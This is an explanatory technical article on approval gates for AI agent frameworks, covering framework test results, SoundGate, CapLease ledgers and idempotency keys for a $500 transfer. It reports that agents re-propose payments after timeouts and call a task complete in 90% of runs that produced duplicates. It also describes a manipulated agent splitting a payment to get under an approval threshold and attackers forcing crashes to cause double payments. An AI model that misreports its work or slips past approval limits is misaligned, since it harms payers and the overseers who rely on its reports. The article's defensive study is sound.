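| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
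| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Not tested | Yes, on a worker thread | The error arrives only after the action |

In the five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action, some effects also occurred while approval was pending, so the rejection came too late to prevent them. CrewAI asks for a person's opinion only after the tool has run.

The table gives only pass-or-fail results, so it doesn't show how often the failures occur in a company's daily use. Khan got the same results in at least three separate environments, which shows that the failures are repeatable. Actions happen twice because both versions of LangGraph restart a step. The three frameworks that passed keep a record of completed work and reuse it when they resume.

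Whether a cancelled tool stops depends on how its programmer wrote it. In Python, a framework can usually stop an asynchronous function at the next point where it waits, but a tool on a separate worker thread keeps running after the framework stops waiting for it. In JavaScript, even the asynchronous tool finished its work after being cancelled. Cancelling may therefore stop one payment tool but not another, so the boundary should report a cancelled payment as "outcome unknown" until it has checked with the bank.

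The OpenAI kit avoids part of the timeout problem by rejecting, when the program starts, any time limit set on a tool that it can't interrupt. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no time limit for a whole run in the versions tested, so Khan set the deadline in the surrounding program.

LangGraph also has a graceful shutdown, which an operator could mistake for an emergency stop. It lets the current node finish, including all its retries, and stops before the next one starts. If the bank is refusing connections when the operator asks for a shutdown, the node may keep trying and make the payment minutes later.

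### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, a program called SoundGate, runs separately from the framework. Developers wrap each tool in a short piece of code that asks the gate for permission just before the tool acts. The request names the run and a key for the action, and the gate applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
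3. If someone has rejected this action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, release it.

LangGraph may still run the node twice, but the gate blocks the email the second time. The first rule applies to a tool that keeps running after a cancellation. If the wrapper can't reach the gate, the wrapper blocks the action, so the design fails closed. In Khan's tests, SoundGate stopped every failure he had found in the six frameworks and still released legitimate approved actions.

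SoundGate provides at-most-once execution, so an approved action may never happen. It records the release before the tool acts, and if the tool crashes in between, SoundGate blocks the retry as a duplicate and the supplier goes unpaid. It blocks the retry even if the bank recognises idempotency keys and could safely accept the repeated request. The wrapper can resend the payment with the same key while the wrapper is still running, but after a crash somebody has to check whether the payment went through.

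The gate adds little delay. It took a median of about 53 microseconds to handle a request when it kept its records in memory, and 7 to 11 milliseconds when it saved each decision to disk first. Khan also ran 20 episodes of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, with the gate approving every change immediately. The gate released all 20 changes the agent made, adding a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each.

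The wrapper takes 22 lines of Python or 42 of JavaScript, but finding every tool that needs it takes longer, and any forgotten tool bypasses the gate. Khan's answer is to have Linux block a tool's network connections to anything except the gate, so a forgotten tool produces an error the first time it runs. A company that does this must still permit a route to the bank for approved payments.

Khan used formal methods to check a model of the gate's rules and compared the model with the working code over 12 million operations. In doing so, he found and fixed two defects, one of which could have released the same action twice. As with CommitGate, the evidence that the repair works comes from its author.

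### How often the failures matter

Khan writes that on ordinary tasks, current frontier models mostly issue consequential calls one at a time, and the gap through which effects escape a pending approval then stays "latent". He recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude used tools on τ-bench's shop and airline tasks. Most of the calls that a model issued together only read information. GPT-4o combined two or more changes in 9 of the 52 turns in which it made a consequential call, and Claude never did.

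This is a good reason not to conclude that the five failed frameworks routinely ignore their users' rejections. It is a weaker reason to leave the gap open, because the behavior comes from the models and seems to depend on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o tasks with two independent consequential steps, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it issued both together in all 500 runs. The reference solutions for 60 of τ-bench's 165 shop and airline tasks also require at least two changes. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may issue actions together more or less often.

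The qualification doesn't apply to the doubled email. When LangGraph resumes, it repeats whatever came before the pause, even if the model makes one call at a time. A worker thread keeps running after cancellation regardless of the model. Khan found six public reports of actions or steps repeated on resuming and two of work that continued after cancellation. He treats these counts as a minimum, not as a rate.

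LangGraph's handling of resumed nodes has changed little since the tests. According to LangChain's documentation, which now covers version 1.2.12, a resumed node still restarts from its first line, as it does in the JavaScript version. LangChain presents this as the intended design and leaves any fixes to developers. The documentation also lists an error for nodes that exceed their own time limits, but these limits are different from the whole-run deadline that Khan tested.

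The OpenAI kit had reached at least version 0.23.1 when Santos-Grueiro examined it, well past the 0.17.7 in Khan's table. A company that depends on one of these results should repeat the test on the version it runs, and again after each upgrade. To test resuming, it needs only a step that writes a line to a log and then asks for approval. If the log contains two lines after someone answers the request, anything else the company's steps do before a pause will also happen twice.

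## Agents that request the same action again: the CapLease experiments

A key built from the run, the step and the tool call's identifier stays the same when LangGraph reruns a node. It changes when the model requests the same payment again, because each new call gets a new identifier. A model may repeat a request whenever a reply doesn't make clear whether the payment went through.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, measured how often agents do this and designed CapLease, a program that keeps a re-proposal from causing a second payment. Their example is also a $500 transfer. Suppose the boundary turns each approval into a token that works only once:

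1. The manager confirms the transfer at 10:00, and the boundary issues token A.
2. The bank accepts token A and moves $500, but its reply never arrives.
3. The model sees a timeout and proposes the transfer again.
4. The boundary finds that the manager's confirmation is still valid, so it issues token B.
5. The bank has never seen token B, so it moves another $500.

No token was used twice, so checking the list of used tokens would not reveal the problem. Xu and colleagues call this "semantic replay": an authorization takes effect more often than the user allowed, even though each token works only once.

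### Why the key has to come from the confirmation

An idempotency key based on the approval request's number prevents the second payment only if the boundary links both calls to the same request. If the boundary treats the re-proposal as a new action and creates request 7042, the key changes too.

Other sources for the key fail in different ways:

| Source of the key | The model re-proposes one payment | The user wants two identical payments |
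|---|---|---|
| Token or call identifier | New key, so the bank pays twice | New key, so the bank makes both payments |
| Arguments | Same key, so the bank pays once | Same key, so the bank makes only one payment |
| Arguments and the current hour | The bank pays twice if the hour has changed | The bank makes only one payment if the hour is the same |
| The user's confirmation | Same key, so the bank pays once | Separate confirmations, so the bank makes both payments |

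Published designs derive the key from some of the weaker sources. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) uses selected arguments. By default, it returns the first result for any repeat within 24 hours. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) hashes the agent's identity, the action, its content and a block of time. Neither key contains anything to distinguish a second payment the user wants from one the model has merely requested again.

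Letting the model write the key is riskier still. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent generate its own reference number for each transfer at a simulated bank. After the payment, a crash made the framework restore an earlier state, and the agent wrote a new number. The bank paid twice in all 10 trials with the restored state and in none of the 10 without it. A dishonest payee who runs one of the agent's other tools could cause the crash on purpose. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes a similar attack in which LangGraph repeats the payment step.

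A model can also choose the wrong key even when given the right one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models the valid key for a timed-out request and another key that did not apply. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labeled the other key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra used the valid key every time. The boundary can remove the risk for all models by attaching the key itself and ignoring any key the model supplies.

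### One action, one confirmation, one budget

CapLease identifies an authorization by three things:

α = (σ, e, b)

Here σ is the action, e is the user's confirmation of it, and b is the budget, the number of times the action may take effect. For the $500 transfer, b is 1. The action σ consists of the user, the operation, its complete arguments and its target. CapLease converts the operation and the arguments to a standard form and hashes them.

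CapLease also records which agent may carry out the action, in which session and task, and under which versions of the policy and the tool's description. These details limit who can use the authorization, but changing them does not create a new one. If it did, the agent could get another $500 by starting a new session. If the agent delegates the transfer to another agent, that agent's share comes out of the same budget.

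The ledger is a database that allows only one record for each pair of action and confirmation. If an agent proposes the same action again under the same confirmation, the ledger returns the existing record. This works only if every copy of a confirmation carries the same identifier. Otherwise, one decision will produce two budgets when the manager double-clicks "Approve" or the approval application sends the answer twice.

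Each permitted use is a slot in the record, and it moves from Issued to Prepared to Committed:

| Transition | What CapLease checks | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | The confirmation covers this action, user and budget, and no record exists for the pair | A record with b slots, each marked Issued |
| Prepare | The authorization is genuine and has not expired, the right agent is using it for the same action, the policy and tool description are current, and the slot is still Issued | The slot as Prepared, with its idempotency key |
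| Commit | The receipt from the receiving service contains the same key | The slot as Committed |

Preparation is an atomic update, so if two workers try to use the same slot, only one succeeds. CapLease computes the key from the record's identifier ν, the slot's number j and the name of the tool:

k = H(ν ‖ j ‖ tool)

For record 7041, the key is a hash of "7041", "1" and "transfer". If the model proposes the same action again, the new call maps to record 7041, so the key stays the same even if the call has a different identifier.

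CapLease marks the slot as Prepared before it contacts the bank. If a crash follows, the slot's state determines what to do:

| Where the crash happens | State of the slot | What recovery does |
|---|---|---|
| Before preparation | Issued | Prepares the slot and sends the transfer for the first time |
| After preparation, before the transfer reaches the bank | Prepared | Sends the transfer with the same key, and the bank pays |
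| After the bank pays, before the commit | Prepared | Sends the transfer with the same key, and the bank returns the first result |
| After the commit | Committed | Sends nothing |

When the slot is Prepared, recovery can't determine which of the two cases applies, but sending the same key is correct in both.

The manager can revoke the authorization only while the slot is Issued. Suppose the boundary prepares the slot at 10:00, the transfer gets lost on the way to the bank, and the manager withdraws the approval at 10:01. Recovery at 10:02 would still make the payment. Under Santos-Grueiro's rule, the receiving service would check the approval again and refuse. CapLease limits how often an approved action happens, so a company that also needs to revoke approvals after the slot is prepared has to add that check.

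### The three limits and the receiving service

Xu and colleagues state the guarantee as three limits. N_issue is the number of slots the ledger makes available, N_admit is the number it allows to run, and N_effect is the number of times the action changes the outside world:

N_issue ≤ b, N_admit ≤ b, N_effect ≤ b

The ledger can enforce the limits on issuing and admission by itself because it controls both, but it cannot control what happens inside the bank. If the bank ignores idempotency keys and recovery resends a transfer that the bank has already made, the supplier is paid twice and has $1,000, while the ledger still shows one slot issued and one admitted.

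The limit on effects therefore holds only if the receiving service applies each key once. Xu and colleagues confirmed this with a service that ignored keys. It duplicated the action when a crash came after the effect but before the receipt. For such services, the boundary still has to search for the result or refer the case to a person.

### How often agents ask again

To measure re-proposals, Xu and colleagues gave agents high-risk actions, a category that includes payments, messages and changes to credentials, and made the outcome uncertain. They combined 3 model families, 282 actions, 4 kinds of uncertain outcome and 3 random seeds, which gives 10,152 runs. The agents produced 4,036 equivalent re-proposals, a rate of 39.8%:

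| What the agent experienced | Rate of equivalent re-proposals |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

The rates for the three families ranged from 36% to 44%, so the behaviour does not belong to one company's models.

These figures count requests, not double payments. Asking again can be reasonable if the boundary recognises the request and returns the original receipt. A boundary that tracked only tokens gave each of the 4,036 re-proposals a new token, while CapLease issued no new tokens for them.

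In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) counted actual duplicates in a simulation with nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Li told the agents to perform each action exactly once, and most services let them look up earlier actions. After a lost acknowledgement, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before trying again. When the first request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. The lookup found nothing, the agent sent the request again, and then both requests took effect. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending still caused a duplicate.

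A good model with a lookup tool may therefore do much better than the 58% in the table, but only when the first request has already finished. Li's results also support using a fixed key. In a version of the test where every service accepted keys, agents facing delayed requests reused the original key in 432 retries, and none caused a duplicate. When the first attempt had no key, 68% of 56 retries caused a duplicate. Two agents wrote a new key for the retry, and both duplicated the action. Li recommends that the software around the model assign one key to each intended action.

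In Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so its own report would rarely reveal the mistake.

### CapLease beside other defences

Xu and colleagues compared CapLease with other defences on 282 workflows. Progent applies rules about which tools an agent may use, PACT tracks where each argument came from, and AIRGuard checks authority when the agent acts. SUDP, by Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, ties a signed permission to one exact operation. The table shows how often each type of failure got through:

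| System | Unauthorised first action | Changed arguments | New token for a used approval | Same token used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Use limits without an authority check | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CapLease with an authority check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
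| Server ledger with an authority check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Progent, PACT and AIRGuard can do their job correctly and still score 100%, because they decide whether an action is allowed, and a second $500 transfer is as allowed as the first. A limit on the number of uses does not check whether an action should have been authorised, so a boundary needs both the permission check and the limit.

SUDP's 100% needs more qualification. In the protocol Yu and colleagues specify, the user signs every permission, which includes a single-use random value, and sets how many times the permission may be used. A second permission for the transfer would require a second signature, but Xu and colleagues' test allowed a new permission under the same confirmation. That could happen if software signs for the user, which SUDP permits by letting an agent take the signing role. If the manager signs on their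 own device, the boundary can't produce the second permission by itself, though the manager might sign again by mistake.

The last row is the most useful for a company choosing a design. CapLease gives the executing agent a signed document that describes the authorization. The server ledger keeps the same records and makes the same transitions, but gives the agent only a reference to its record. The ledger prevented the same failures as CapLease in every comparison, so the protection comes from the stored record and its atomic updates rather than the signed document. A company whose actions all pass through one server can use an ordinary database table. The signed document helps when separate components need to read the terms of the authorization.

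Xu and colleagues also killed and restarted the program in 12,000 test schedules covering 12 points of failure. When the receiving service recognised keys, no used authorization became available again and no action happened twice. In 7,896 further tests with budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10, the system never exceeded a limit. It also allowed all 1,128 legitimate budgets to be used in full, so it did not stay within the limits by refusing everything.

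The three transitions together took an average of 0.92 milliseconds, and 95% of runs finished within 1.41 milliseconds.

### A user who wants two identical payments

Suppose the company owes the supplier two instalments of $500. CapLease can represent this as two confirmations with a budget of 1 each, or as one confirmation with a budget of 2. In both cases the two payments have different keys, because either the record or the slot differs.

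The budget of 2 is convenient but leaves some ambiguity. If the bank makes the first payment but the result never reaches the model, and the model proposes the payment again, that proposal looks exactly like a request for the second instalment. The boundary may then use the second slot, and the supplier receives both instalments at once. The total cannot exceed $1,000, but the second instalment may not be due until next month. Separate confirmations with separate dates are safer when the timing matters.

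A new confirmation always creates a new budget, so CapLease can't protect a manager who approves the same payment twice by mistake. When an agent proposes an action again, the boundary should therefore look for an earlier authorization of the same action before it requests a new confirmation. If it finds one, it should return the receipt or continue the recovery. If the user does want another payment, the new request should show the earlier one and its outcome.

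### Two wordings of one action

The boundary can recognise a re-proposal only if it can match calls that mean the same thing but are written differently. The model might write the amount as `500` in one call and `500.00` in the next, or name the supplier in one and give its account number in the other. A plain hash treats each pair as two different actions.

CapLease uses rules for each tool to convert equivalent arguments into the same form, and rejects ambiguous calls. Xu and colleagues tested the rules on 324 pairs of equivalent calls and 324 pairs with different effects, covering 27 high-risk tools. The number of equivalent pairs that the system missed fell from 45 (13.9%) to 3 (0.9%). It never treated two different actions as the same, but with only 324 such pairs tested, the true error rate could still be almost 1%.

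If CapLease treats a repeated request as a different action, the manager's earlier confirmation does not match it, and the call needs a new one. As before, the danger is that the manager will confirm it and the payment will be made twice. Treating two different actions as the same is worse, because approval of a payment to one supplier could then cover a payment to another. The rules should therefore merge two calls only when their effects are certainly the same.

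Writing rules for every tool takes work, so Zheng and colleagues propose using a language model for the comparison. The model would ignore differences in request numbers and timestamps but flag a new amount or recipient. They have not built this part, and they acknowledge that the model could misjudge a call or that an attacker could trick it. A company that tries this should require a new confirmation whenever the model's verdict is uncertain.

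### What agents do after a refusal

A boundary that recognises repeated requests will refuse some of them, and the agent must then find another way to continue. Xu and colleagues tested how well agents do this on 100 tasks under attack. The agents completed 9 safely with the least informative refusals, 37 when the boundary returned structured feedback, and 55 when they also used the stated reason for the refusal to revise their plans. In a separate set of 35 tasks, none of the forms of feedback led to an unsafe action.

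Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, found a smaller benefit. They ran five Qwen models on customer-service tasks and compared a bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm:

| | Bare refusal | Refusal with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that did not run | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions later carried out properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
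| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The rise in completed tasks may be due to chance. Many refused calls also had no permitted version, such as changes to another customer's order, so no agent could have recovered all of them. Feedback had a clearer effect on repetition. After bare refusals, one small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions, almost two per action. With feedback, it made 144 blocked calls for 104 distinct actions.

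*Tool Approvals*, from Vercel's agent-building library AI SDK, suggests a simpler way to prevent repeated requests, which is to add this instruction to the model's prompt: "When a tool execution is not approved, do not retry it". The instruction is appropriate when a manager has refused the action, but a model can ignore it, so the boundary should also store the denial and apply it to any equivalent call. LeanGuard's results suggest that giving the model a reason for the denial would also help, and the AI SDK lets developers attach one.

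The instruction is also too broad if developers report every failure as "not approved". *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends a different message for each kind of ending. Applied to the $500 transfer, with the stored denial and CapLease's record added, the messages might be:

| What happened | What the boundary tells the agent |
|---|---|
| The manager denied the transfer | It did not run; do not request it again |
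| The request closed without an answer | It did not run and nobody refused it; you may ask again |
| A crash left the outcome unknown | It may have run; check before repeating it |
| The transfer had already gone through | It ran once; here is the original receipt |

Detailed reasons for a refusal can also help an attacker. If a refusal reveals that payments above $400 need approval, a manipulated agent could split a $500 payment into two of $250. CapLease would treat them as separate actions with separate authorizations, so the upstream policy has to limit the total.

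### What the results depend on

The paper is a preprint that lists the models only in a supplement. The agents used test tools, and the researchers created the uncertain outcomes. The 39.8% figure is therefore good evidence that re-proposals are common under those conditions, but it is not an estimate of how often a company's agent will make them in ordinary use.

The zeros for CapLease follow partly from its design, because its database allows only one record for each action and confirmation if the program works as intended. The crash tests are more informative because they could have exposed errors in the transitions. An independent team would still need to test the program with real payment services, whose keys expire and whose rules differ.

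CapLease also depends on trusted information from outside. Before it counts anything, an upstream check uses descriptions of the tools, the source of each instruction and the company's policy to decide whether the action is allowed. Xu and colleagues introduced one error at a time into these inputs and ran 9,584 security cases:

| Error in the trusted information | Unsafe actions allowed |
|---|---|
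| None | 0% |
| The company's policy is missing | 1.5% |
| Text from outside counts as the user's instruction | 94.1% |
| A tool that changes something carries the label "read-only" | 97.1% |

If a developer wrongly labels the bank transfer "read-only", the upstream check lets it through and CapLease does not correct the mistake. Signatures on the tool descriptions stop an attacker from changing the label later, but they don't show that the label was right in the first place. A stricter default would catch nr-llm's undeclared tools but not a wrong label, so somebody has to check the labels that developers supply.

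The ledger must never return to an earlier state. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report in which a single-use token reappeared after operators restored a database from a snapshot. If operators restored CapLease's ledger to a moment when record 7041 was still Issued, the boundary could send the transfer again. It would compute the same key, so the bank would recognise the repeat if it still stored that key. If the backup predated record 7041, the same confirmation could produce a new record with a new key, and the bank would not recognise the repeat.
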